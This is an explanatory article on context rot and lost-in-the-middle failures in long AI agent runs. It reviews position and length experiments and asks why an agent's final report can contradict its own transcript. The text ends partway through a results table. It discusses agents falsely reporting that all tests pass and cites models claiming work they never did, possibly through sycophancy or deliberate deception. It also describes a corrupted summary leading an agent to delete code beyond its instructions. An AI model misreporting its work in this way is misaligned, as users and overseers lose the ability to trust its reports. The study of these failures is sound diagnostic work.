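# Context rot and lost-in-the-middle failures in long AI agent runs

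## How an agent's report can come to contradict its own transcript

Context rot is the decline in how reliably a large language model uses its input as that input grows longer, even when the input contains the information the model needs. In a related pattern called lost in the middle, models use facts near the start or end of a long input better than facts in between. Both patterns matter for AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line to carry out long tasks, because much of what an agent reads is the record of its own earlier work.

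After editing code for an hour, an agent tells its user what it did, and sometimes its own log proves that report wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists declaring a half-finished job done among the failures that appear only when a model works over many steps. Context rot is a fairly innocent explanation, in which the model lost track of one fact in a very long record. It is harder to tell how often context rot is the cause, because at least three other things can produce the same wrong report.

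### The agent loop

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Software splits the text into tokens and converts each one into a number that stands for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces its answer one token at a time. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can handle in one call. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* gives a window of 1 million tokens for its recent Claude models and 200,000 for the others. The page compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used to train the model.

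*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, carries out a task by calling a model repeatedly. Codex places the user's request after a set of instructions and tool descriptions and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, Codex runs the command, appends the call and its output to the earlier text, and queries the model again. This can continue for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a message for the user instead.

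The software that does all this sending and appending around the model is the harness. The growing record of messages, tool calls and tool results is the transcript, and one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the closing message, is a run. That closing message is the final report. A turn, below, means one pass round the loop: one output from the model and the tool result that answers it. (Bolin uses the word more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the reply.)

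The model keeps nothing from one pass to the next. Its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during a run, and Codex sends each request afresh with the full history, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Unlike a programmer, who may remember in the afternoon that a test failed that morning, an agent at turn 100 has only the text in its input. If turn 30 is missing from that text, the model has no memory of it. The agent can still check the outside world by rerunning the tests or opening a file, but what it finds enters the transcript as another tool result.

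The model generates the final report as new text from the transcript. The basic loop has no step that looks up the relevant log entries or compares the finished report with them.

### Where the two names come from

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) credits the term "context rot" to Workaccount2, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, whose remark he reposted on 18 June 2025. Judging from use rather than measurement, the commenter complained that output quality drops quickly as the context grows, especially when it fills with distractions and dead ends, and said the decline starts at around 100,000 tokens for Google's Gemini 2.5. A month later, Chroma used the term as the title of a technical report on 18 models, *Context Rot* (2025).

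The meaning of "context rot" has narrowed since Workaccount2 wrote of models that "poison their own context", which would include a model led astray by its own earlier mistakes. Anthropic's engineering blog defines the term only by recall, which becomes less accurate as the number of tokens in the context window grows. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that matters most for false reports, that accuracy drops even when all the relevant information remains present. The narrow sense is useful here because it distinguishes failing to use a fact in the context from no longer having it.

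The older term, "lost in the middle", comes from the title of a paper by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), who plotted accuracy against the position of the needed fact and found a U-shaped curve.

Context rot depends on how much text is in the model's context when it writes. Neither that term nor "lost in the middle" refers to the length of the task. *The Horizon Gap* distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number of tokens a model can attend to at once, a distinction that people who talk about long runs often miss. The first is a property of the task and the second of the model. A harness that summarises aggressively can carry a task of many hundreds of steps through a short context, so a run can take many hours or steps without putting much text in front of the model at once.

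### One run, four causes

Suppose an agent works on a coding task for 150 turns, at about 1,000 tokens a turn. At turn 70 it runs the test suite and one test fails. The agent moves on to another part of the task and never fixes the failure or reruns the suite. At turn 150 it reports that all tests pass.

This is an overclaim, a false report in which the agent claims more success than the transcript shows. By the time the agent writes it, the transcript holds some 150,000 tokens, and the failure appears about 70,000 tokens in, a little before the midpoint. Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because the transcript fits in a 200,000-token window and fills only 15% of a million-token window. If the harness hasn't altered the transcript, it has sent the line with the failure to the model 80 times since turn 70.

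**The fact never entered the context.** Test suites can print thousands of lines, and a harness may truncate long tool output before passing it to the model. If the truncation removes a test failure, the model receives only a list of passing tests. A final report that all tests passed then contradicts the state of the code but not the transcript, which never contained the failure.

Hidden reasoning creates a subtler version of the same gap. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and products differ in whether they keep it for later turns. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a page for developers, describes a conversation in which each step's input and output carry over but its reasoning tokens are dropped. According to Bolin, Codex sends the reasoning back in encrypted form along with the tool results. Anthropic's interface removes the reasoning of earlier exchanges on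 older models and keeps it by default on newer ones. If the agent decided at turn 70, only in its reasoning, to come back to the failing test later, a system that discards reasoning would show subsequent turns the failure but not the plan to return to it.

**The fact entered the context, but the harness later removed it.** When a transcript approaches a set size, many harnesses replace its earlier parts with a summary. This is called compaction, and it can happen before the context window is full. According to *Slipstream*, Anthropic recommends compacting at roughly 50,000 to 100,000 tokens for complex work and at 5,000 to 20,000 for some other workloads, so a harness could easily compact a 150,000-token run and include turn 70 in the part it summarises. If the summary omits the failing test, the agent continues from a context with no record of the failure, and its final report may be faithful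 to that context.

About 90% of the compaction failures that Chen and colleagues examined were omissions. In the rest, the summary altered or invented something. One agent had finished removing calls to a function from one file and was supposed to leave a second file alone. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the tests broke. Someone who read only the later turns would notice nothing odd, because each step followed sensibly from the corrupted summary.

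Much more history was lost during the training of T1, a Tencent model for command-line tasks. *T1* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) describes a training campaign in which the context budget did not match the length of summary the system requested, and 98.3% of full-summary attempts failed. The fallback kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents then repeated work they had already completed, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit their time limits. Training still produced runs and rewards as usual, which is part of why such a fault is easy to miss. The paper describes repetition and delay but no false reports, though an agent that has lost its history could presumably also claim work it never did.

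**The fact is present, but the model does not use it.** At turn 150, the line showing the failing test is still in the input, but the model writes its final report as if it were not. This is a recall failure, the kind that context rot and lost-in-the-middle effects would cause. The model writes a fluent sentence in place of the fact it failed to recall, and at the end of a coding task "all tests pass" is a likely one. The usual word for this is confabulation, which means filling a gap in recall with a plausible statement, without intent to mislead.

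In the stronger form of recall failure, a model might answer incorrectly even when asked directly whether any test failed. In the weaker form, it might answer that question correctly but omit the failure when summarizing 150 turns if nobody asks about turn 70. Testing the model with direct questions would detect only the stronger form, but writing a final report is much closer to the second situation.

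**The fact is present and the model uses it, but the report is still false.** The agent might mention the failing test in its reasoning at turn 150 and still report that all tests pass. Training could have rewarded claims of success or taught the model to tell users what they would like to hear (sycophancy), or the model might be deceiving the user on purpose. Halstead and Westover, in a post about OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, observe that models sometimes claim to have accomplished tasks beyond their abilities, and that without visible reasoning one often can't tell whether the cause is hallucination, sycophancy or deceit. They asked o3-mini for the result of a piece of code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly. From such cases they conclude that the written reasoning frequently reveals intentional deception. Whether or not that reading is right, o3-mini made the false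 claim in reply to a single request, so an agent can misreport its work without a long history.

### Telling the causes apart, and why it matters

Codex ends a run by displaying a closing message and waiting for the next instruction. If that message is a false "all tests pass", the user can't tell from it whether the harness cut the log, a summary dropped the failure, the model missed it, or the model detected it and still reported success. To find out, the user has to open a record about as long as a novel.

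Even someone with the complete log and the exact input to the last call can only partly determine what went wrong. They can check whether that input included the failing test. If it didn't, truncation or compaction is the likely cause. (In newer versions of Codex, outsiders may be unable to check this because the compacted history includes an encrypted item that only OpenAI's servers can read.) If the input did include the failure, the transcript alone can't show whether the model failed to recall it or recalled it and made a false statement anyway. Visible reasoning can help. If the model mentions the failing test just before the report, that is good evidence that it recalled the failure, but the lack of a mention proves little, since a model need not write down everything that shapes its answer.

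The distinction matters because people want to know whether an agent lied to them. In a post about detecting lies on the company's Alignment Science blog, Anthropic researchers work with models that generate statements they believe to be false. They describe an honest model as one whose text is truthful to the best of its knowledge. By that standard, an agent that never received information about the failure, or lost it to a bad summary, did not lie when it reported success. It may have been careless if the output was visibly incomplete and it did not say so.

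Recall failure makes it hard to judge whether a report is dishonest when it contradicts a fact 80,000 tokens back in the model's input. It seems better to ask whether the fact played any part in producing the report than whether it was in the input. If everything in the input counted as known, every contradicted report would be dishonest, and the word would no longer distinguish a model that overlooked a line from one that concealed it. The fact's role is harder to establish, because it depends on the model's processing and not on the text of the transcript. Anyone who alleges deception has to show that the model was drawing on the fact, and anyone who blames context rot has to show that this model loses facts of this kind at this length and depth, not just that the run was long.

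A wrong diagnosis also leads to the wrong repair. Suppose the developers make the agent rerun the full test suite at turn 149, with a short list of failures at the top of the output. A fresh result right before the report would make up for a truncated log, a faulty summary or a recall failure. It would not fix a model that could already recall the failure and misreported it anyway. If the agent still reports that all tests pass, distance within the transcript no longer plausibly explains the false report.

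## Experiments that move a fact within the context

Showing that a fact's position caused an agent's error requires evidence that the model would have used the fact if it were elsewhere in the context. A recorded transcript can't provide this, because each event in it has only one position. An experimenter can get that evidence by building an input, asking the model about one fact in it, then moving the fact and asking again.

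### The U-shaped curve of 2023

Liu and colleagues varied the position of the answer in the context, using 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. They gave the model 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens each, followed by the question. One passage contained the answer. The rest were distractors, texts that resemble the needed one but do not answer the question. For these, the researchers used the passages that a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. They placed the answering passage first, fifth, tenth and so on, and kept everything else the same. They counted a reply as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it.

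They also tested each model with no passages at all, which measures how many answers it can give from training alone, and with only the answering passage. These are the scores of three of the models on 20 passages:

| Model | No passages | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Answering passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 88.3% |
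| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 81.9% |

The GPT-3.5-Turbo row shows the well-known U-shaped pattern. With the answering passage in tenth place, the model scored slightly lower than it did with no passages. This result may not generalize to other models or longer inputs. With 20 passages, only the two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell below their no-passage scores, and for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct the difference between the best and worst positions was under 5 points. The input was also only about 3,000 tokens, the length of three turns in the 150-turn coding run described earlier.

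In the second task, the researchers gave the model a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one identifier. The model can't answer from training, and it only has to match a string, not judge relevance. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every length. The 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position among 300 pairs, but scored 100% when the researchers put the request both before and after the list. Repeating the request in the Wikipedia task hardly changed how accuracy varied with position.

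An agent usually faces the harder version of this task, in which the information comes before the question. For example, it might read a test log at turn 70, long before it needs to know which tests failed. It also can't fall back on knowledge from training, as the model that scored 56.1% without documents could, because the results of a new test run aren't in its training data. If it fails to use the log line, it can only guess.

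Liu and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the U-shaped effect of position on accuracy. Replacing the distractors with random passages raised accuracy, but the effect remained. It also remained when they shuffled the distractors and told the model that the order was random, so the model was not just treating the list as search results ranked by relevance. GPT-4, tested on 500 of the questions, scored higher but showed the same U shape. The smallest Llama-2 model showed only recency bias, which is better accuracy for text near the end. The two larger sizes also showed primacy bias, which is better accuracy for text at the start.

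Every one of these models is obsolete, and nobody should use the figures above to estimate what a current agent forgets.

### What changes as the window fills

Later results conflicted. Experiments on inputs under 6,000 tokens tended to find positional effects, while some work at around 100,000 tokens found no dip in the middle. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) proposed that the number of tokens was the wrong measure of length, because an input of 8,000 tokens can fill one model's context window but only a small part of another's. They instead divided the length of the input by the size of the window.

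They took six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, put a short passage with the needed facts at the start, middle or end, and padded it with irrelevant text until the input filled between 6% and 100% of the window. From the accuracies $A_F$, $A_M$ and $A_L$ at the first, middle and last positions they computed

$$\text{primacy} = A_F - A_M, \qquad \text{recency} = A_L - A_M,$$

and defined the strength of the lost-in-the-middle effect as the sum of the two when both are positive, and as zero otherwise. For a sense of scale, GPT-3.5-Turbo's row in the table above gives 22.0 + 9.4 = 31.4 points, and Claude-1.3's gives 3.1 + 3.3 = 6.4.

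The U-shaped curve appeared across the models when the input filled up to about half of the context window. With longer inputs, accuracy for facts at the start dropped to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy for facts at the end held up, so accuracy depended on how close a fact was to the end. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best on reasoning questions when the facts came last, next best when they were in the middle and worst when they came first. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests, had already reported something similar for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, where accuracy was often higher for facts in the middle than for facts at the start.

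The transcript of the coding run, with its test failure near the midpoint, fills 75% of a 200,000-token window but only 15% of a million-token one. If the pattern held for today's models, the failure would be at the low point of the U-shaped accuracy curve in the larger window. In the smaller one, a model would retrieve the user's original instructions less reliably than the failure. I would not rely on the 50% mark, because none of the six models has a window above 128,000 tokens, and the advertised maximum may have little to do with the text lengths used in most of a model's training. Veseli and colleagues suspect that training on short texts causes the U-shaped curve at shorter lengths.

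The other result is more reliable and bears more directly on recall. Each puzzle came with two questions. If a puzzle says that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, one question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text states. The other asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which the model has to infer. When a model answered the first question correctly, it answered the second correctly 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. When it got the first wrong, it answered the second correctly 35% to 52% of the time, which is about what guessing yields on a yes-or-no question. Among the puzzles where the model got the first question right, position made much less difference to the inference, and for some models almost none. Position therefore seems to interfere mainly with finding the fact, and this seems to cause much of the damage to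 reasoning.

### Facts that lie apart

To see that "all tests pass" is false, the model has to connect the failure at turn 70 with the lack of any later fix or rerun. In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) tested questions of this kind, called multi-hop questions, which need two to four documents out of 20. Four documents can occupy 20 places in 4,845 ways, so they sampled a handful of arrangements, some with the needed documents side by side and some with distractors between them.

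Accuracy was generally higher when the documents were close together. A fact could therefore be hard to use because it was far from another fact, as well as because it was far from the start and end of the context. Asking the model to reason step by step helped in most cases but did not remove the differences between arrangements.

Baker and colleagues also tried shortening the documents with automatic summaries. This flattened the curve but lowered overall accuracy for the models trained to follow instructions, probably because the summaries dropped information the questions needed. Compacting an agent's context during a run involves the same tradeoff. The tested models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and two models with 7 billion parameters, which are as outdated as the 2023 models. How much separation lowers accuracy in current models is still an open question.

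### The dispute over practical size

In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) argue that a position effect found in the laboratory may be too small to notice in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and pastes the best matches into the model's input. They base this argument on the fact, overlooked in earlier experiments, that distractors also have positions in the input.

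The study scored how distracting a passage is by the probability that a model answers from it instead of saying that it holds no answer. Highly distracting passages scored 36% to 44% at the start or end of the list and 28% to 34% in the middle, so the start and end increase a passage's influence whether it is right or wrong. Search systems also return relevant and distracting passages together. With the better search methods, over 60% of questions had at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten results, so moving the top results to the start and end of the list promotes distracting passages as well as relevant ones.

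Putting the top-ranked passages in the positions where the model had done best improved scores little. With five retrieved passages, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.7% with this ordering and 71.0% with a random one. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.3% and 75.5% across five orderings. None of the differences from random order was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that people who build search tools should not spend time rearranging passages, but weaker evidence that position doesn't matter. Random order sometimes puts the right passage in a bad place, and an average over many questions does not show which answers would have changed in another order. The positional effect was also small before any strong distractor was added. With five passages, Qwen's accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.7% depending on the right one's position. A list of five short passages barely has a middle, so part of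 the small effect may come from the short input rather than from distractors.

For agents, the finding about distractors may be the more useful half of the paper. In a transcript, every test run that passed is a strong distractor for one that failed. If the agent ran unrelated tests at turn 148 and they passed, their output closely resembles the failure and sits where these results suggest a distractor would most affect the model's answer. When Cuconasu and colleagues added one strong distractor in last place, Qwen's accuracy fell by about 7 points wherever the right passage was, a larger drop than position alone had caused.

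### Models of 2025 and 2026

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun of the 2023 experiment. The researchers again used 20 documents and five positions, but took 500 questions per language from another collection and tested models from the small Qwen3-1.7B up to DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the earlier experiment. Two points on 500 questions is about ten questions, and chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of five scores, so the effect in English is close to zero for the strongest models. The gaps were mostly larger in other languages. DeepSeek-V4's was 2.7 points in English and 6.2 in Arabic.

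Simple lookup also seems to work on longer inputs, at least for some models. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, McKinnon (2025) hid 26 facts, known as needles, in long documents to test whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could find each one. The model retrieved all 26 regardless of position, even when the input was near its limit of over a million tokens.

Some other models tested in the same period do lose accuracy when the fact is in the middle of the context. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports near-perfect extraction at all depths for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, but a dip to about 80% at the exact midpoint for ChatGPT-5-mini. Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy on questions that needed an inference followed a U-shaped curve, falling to nearly 50% in the middle and recovering toward the end. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) also finds a U-shaped curve in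 three sizes of Qwen3, a family in which Li and colleagues measured only modest gaps. Raising the model's attention to the middle passages could flatten or even invert the curve, which shows that the information there was usable.

On material other than encyclopedia passages, accuracy often rises or falls steadily as the needed text moves later in the input, instead of following a U-shaped curve. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on long-context questions about program code, most models became more accurate as that text moved toward the end. Without answer options to choose from, Granite-4-8B answered 15.6% correctly with the needed text at the start, 35.6% in the middle and 62.2% at the end. *Lost at the End* (2026) reports the opposite trend on multimodal questions, which combine images and text, with 45.2% for the first position, 32.3% for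 the middle and 28.6% for the last. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, consider such variation unsurprising, since any drop on a long task combines the effects of the model's own bias, the task's difficulty and the input's length. Training data can also change the curve, and *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) describes how researchers tilted it in an older model, Vicuna-7B, merely by reordering the passages the model trained on.

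The largest recent effects come from moving the task itself. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) placed a school mathematics problem either at the end or in the middle of a long input. With 64,000 tokens of solved problems as the rest of the input, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the test problems placed at the end and 8% of those placed in the middle. Among four newer models, the scores of three (GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6) changed by no more than 4 points between the two positions, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro's score fell from 100% to 68%.

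The researchers then removed the solutions, leaving the target surrounded by unanswered problems, and the scores of all four newer models fell by 16 to 56 points. Even at 8,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 100% to 68%. This appears to conflict with Li and colleagues' conclusion that models which reason at length before answering are nearly unaffected by position, because three of these four had that reasoning switched on.

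I think the two results are compatible, because a problem in the middle of a hundred similar problems is difficult in a different way. The model has to work out which one to solve. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, which suggests that the models often solved the wrong problem. Adding a second copy of the target problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their normal score at 8,000 tokens. Each condition had only 50 problems, and the experiment didn't test the target at the start, so it can't show whether the curve is a U or a slope.

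The U-shaped curve reported in 2023 no longer holds as a general rule. The strongest models tested answer a plain question about one fact almost equally well wherever the fact appears. Accuracy still varies with position, sometimes widely, for smaller models and for harder or more confusable material. It may follow a U, be higher for recent text or, occasionally, be higher for text at the start. Makers' announcements provide little information about how particular flagship models perform. Zhang and colleagues checked the main results tables for four recent releases and found that none included a standard long-context test, though all listed scores for coding and agent tasks.

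### From passages to transcripts

The 2023 design keeps the question and passages fixed and changes only the order of the passages, so a difference in accuracy across many questions must come from the order. Logs of real agent runs can't establish this kind of causal result. The design also makes "lost in the middle" a testable claim that a particular model, with a particular kind of text, would have answered correctly more often if the fact had been elsewhere in the context.

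A transcript differs from a stack of passages in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. Later turns of a run often refer to earlier ones, which Wikipedia paragraphs don't do. If the agent wrote a note about the failing test at turn 71 and copied it into a to-do list at turn 140, the fact appears three times, including once near the end, and the repeated-problem experiment suggests that the late copy would help a lot. But if the agent instead wrote at turn 71 that the failure looked harmless, that note would be a distractor written by the model itself, which none of these experiments includes.

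The experiments also end with a question that points to the fact, but an agent writing its final report gets no such question. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) is the closest test of text that an agent must act on without such a cue. Researchers put a rule at five positions in a coding agent's file of standing instructions. They detected neither a U-shaped effect of position on compliance nor a steady rise or fall, though their data could not rule out a small U-shaped effect. They tentatively suggest that the lost-in-the-middle effect may be strongest when a model must find a single target to answer a question.

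The order of events in a transcript also carries information. In the 2023 experiments, order shouldn't affect the answer, so any difference between positions counts as an error. In a coding run, however, the result at turn 140 usually replaces the result at turn 70, so a model that favours the later result is usually right. The same preference causes errors when an old failure was never fixed. An experimenter can't test this by moving the failure to turn 140, because the edits that followed it would then come before it, and the transcript would describe a different run.

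## Experiments that lengthen the context

Moving a fact within a context tests the effect of position without changing the amount of text. To test the effect of length, an experimenter can keep the question and the needed fact the same and add other text. For the 150-turn coding run, this can test whether the model would have used the failed test if the transcript had been 5,000 tokens long instead of 150,000.

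If accuracy then drops, the cause could be distractors in the added text or the greater distance between the question and the fact. The model may also struggle to match the question to the fact when there is more text to search, or it may work less well on long inputs, whatever the added text is. In 2024 and 2025, researchers designed tests that removed these possible causes one at a time.

### Advertised length and effective length

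The usual test in 2023 was needle-in-a-haystack, which places one unrelated sentence in a long series of essays and asks the model to retrieve it. Models with long context windows passed it almost perfectly. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they would do as well on anything harder, using 13 computer-generated tasks. In some, the model has to find one needle among many similar ones or list every value stored under one name. In others, it has to follow a chain of variables that copy each other's value, pick out the most frequent words in a list, or answer a question from a set of mostly irrelevant paragraphs. The researchers ran 17 models on inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples per task at each length.

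For each model they reported an effective length, the longest input at which its average accuracy $A(L)$ stayed above a fixed threshold $\tau$:

$$L_{\text{eff}} = \max\{L : A(L) > \tau\}, \qquad \tau = 85.6\%.$$

The threshold is the score of Llama-2-7B, a small older model, at 4,000 tokens. GPT-4, with an advertised context length of 128,000 tokens, scored 96.6% at 4,000 tokens, 87.0% at 64,000 and 81.2% at 128,000, so its effective length was 64,000. Qwen2-72B fell from 96.9% to 53.7% over the same range and had an effective length of 32,000. A version of Llama 3 that another company had extended to a million tokens had an effective length of only 16,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the exception, scoring 94.4% at 128,000 tokens.

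These models are now outdated, but people still use the idea of an effective length. One weakness of the idea is that a fixed threshold mixes a model's general ability with its rate of decline. LWM, a 7-billion-parameter model with a million-token window, lost about 17 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, much less than Qwen2-72B. But its effective length was under 4,000 tokens, because its starting score of 82.3% was already below the threshold.

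Hsieh and colleagues examined the errors of one model, Yi-34B, on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. When they asked for all the values stored under one name, it often repeated some and left out others. An agent that has to report every failed test faces much the same task. When they filled the whole input with needles similar to the target, accuracy fell by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens, and Yi often returned a value located near the correct one. On questions about documents, longer inputs pushed its accuracy toward the level it reached with no documents at all. Some of its answers also matched the ones it gave without documents, which resembles an agent making up a report that all tests pass.

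Hsieh and colleagues say they could not check whether performance on RULER tasks such as variable tracking predicts performance on realistic tasks.

### Questions that share no words with the answer

A model can often pass a needle test by matching words. For example, if a question about the magic number for a named topic repeats a phrase from the needle, the model only has to find that phrase. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed this shortcut. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a sentence about Yuki living next to the Kiasma museum. The two share no useful word, so the model has to use the fact that the museum is in Helsinki.

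NoLiMa tested 13 models with advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half of their scores on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. NoLiMa also avoids the problem with RULER's threshold by setting the threshold at 85% of each model's score on short texts. By that measure, GPT-4o's effective length was 8,000 tokens.

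Chroma objects that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions require outside knowledge, so the test measures both finding the needle and applying that knowledge. Missing knowledge would lower scores on short texts too, though, and GPT-4o's score there was nearly perfect. A long text might still make both tasks harder, and NoLiMa's scores don't separate these effects.

Small open models still have this weakness. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% to 17.2% as the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. Over the same lengths, the two models lost only about 10 points on one of RULER's document-question tasks, so the size of the loss depends heavily on how directly the question points to the fact. The paper's method, which adjusts how the model encodes position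 according to the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%, so some of the original failures involved facts that the model could have used.

In a coding transcript, evidence of failure does not always contain the word "failed". For example, the line "exit code 1" means a command did not succeed, but it shares no words with the question "Did the tests pass?" A model that reliably finds the word "FAILED" in a long log could still miss that line.

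### Chroma's 18 models

Chroma sells search software used in RAG systems, so it benefits if people believe that models handle long inputs badly. It published its code, and readers can compare most of its findings with work by researchers who don't sell such products.

Chroma's report covers models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main experiments, Chroma kept the question and needle the same while lengthening the surrounding text, so a harder question can't explain a drop in performance. It tested eight lengths and 11 needle positions. Most of the results are in charts, which show the direction of each effect better than its size.

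**Similarity between question and needle.** Chroma wrote eight needles for each of two questions. All of them answered the question, but some were closer to its wording than others. Chroma measured this similarity by using embedding models to turn each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) and computing the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For one question the values ran from 0.445 to 0.775. On short inputs, the better models answered correctly even with the least similar needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for these than for the more similar ones. NoLiMa contrasts needles that share words with the question and needles that don't, while Chroma's test varies the similarity by degree and relies less on outside knowledge. The needle's position made no notable difference.

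One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The distractors were similar but wrong answers: advice from a professor, the worst advice from the classmate, advice from a high school classmate, and advice the narrator no longer thought was the best. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the loss in accuracy grew with the length of the input. The last distractor resembles a test result in a transcript that was true when the agent read it but no longer is.

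When they erred, Claude models tended to abstain, replying that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. If an agent lost track of a line about the tests, one that tended to abstain would tell the user it was unsure about them, while one that tended to answer confidently would be more likely to overclaim.

**Text structure.** All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when it left the essays intact. Chroma had expected a needle to stand out more in a coherent text and has no explanation for the opposite result. If the effect is real, it could matter for transcripts, whose turns follow from one another, but results from essays may not carry over to them.

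**Chat histories.** Chroma also tested models on 306 questions from LongMemEval, a test of whether assistants can answer questions about earlier conversations. It gave the models either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better on the short version. Letting models reason before answering raised scores on both versions, but scores were still higher on the short one.

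The gap between the short and long versions was largest for Claude models, mainly because they abstained more. When Chroma asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history did not provide the dates. The comparison can't show that length alone caused such errors, because the long version also required the model to find the relevant parts.

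**Repeated words.** The last experiment tested copying rather than search. Chroma gave models a text that repeated one word, such as "apple", with a single "apples" among them, and told them to copy it exactly. The texts ran from 25 to 10,000 words. Chroma scored each copy by the number of edits needed to turn it into the original, adjusted for length. Accuracy fell in every model family as the text grew. Models placed the odd word correctly most often when it came early in the text. Some models kept repeating the common word until they hit their output limit. Gemini models began producing words that were not in the input at around 500 to 750 words.

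The copying task rules out difficulty as an explanation about as well as any task could. But its output grows with its input, so it tests long writing as well as long reading. An agent's final report is short and does not require copying thousands of identical words.

Academic studies support the part of Chroma's report that suits its business. Hsieh and colleagues had already found that similar needles do more harm in longer inputs, and Modarressi and colleagues that performance drops steeply when the question shares no words with the needle. Neither study has a counterpart to the advantage of shuffled text, so that finding rests on Chroma's evidence alone. Chroma's results also don't show whether a model that fails on a long input missed the fact or found it and used it badly.

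### Finding a fact and using it

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to distinguish those two failures. They split tasks that models do well on when the input is short into evidence and a question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two. The evidence stayed in one piece at the start of the input, where models tend to find it most easily.

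They used four tasks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions, and HumanEval of short programming problems. The fourth, variable summation, lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. In a separate run, the researchers told the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted a recitation as correct only if every character matched. These are the results for two small open models:

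| Model and task | Solved, no added text | Solved, 30,000 tokens added | Recited, no added text | Recited, 30,000 tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, variable summation | 96.0% | 11.0% | 100.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 87.8% | 75.5% | 99.1% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 63.2% | 39.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 57.3% | 9.7% | 100.0% | 89.2% |
| Mistral-v0.3-7B, variable summation | 68.0% | 2.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
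| Mistral-v0.3-7B, GSM8K | 70.6% | 36.4% | 95.3% | 84.6% |
| Mistral-v0.3-7B, MMLU | 54.1% | 33.8% | 97.4% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-v0.3-7B, HumanEval | 34.8% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 91.0% |

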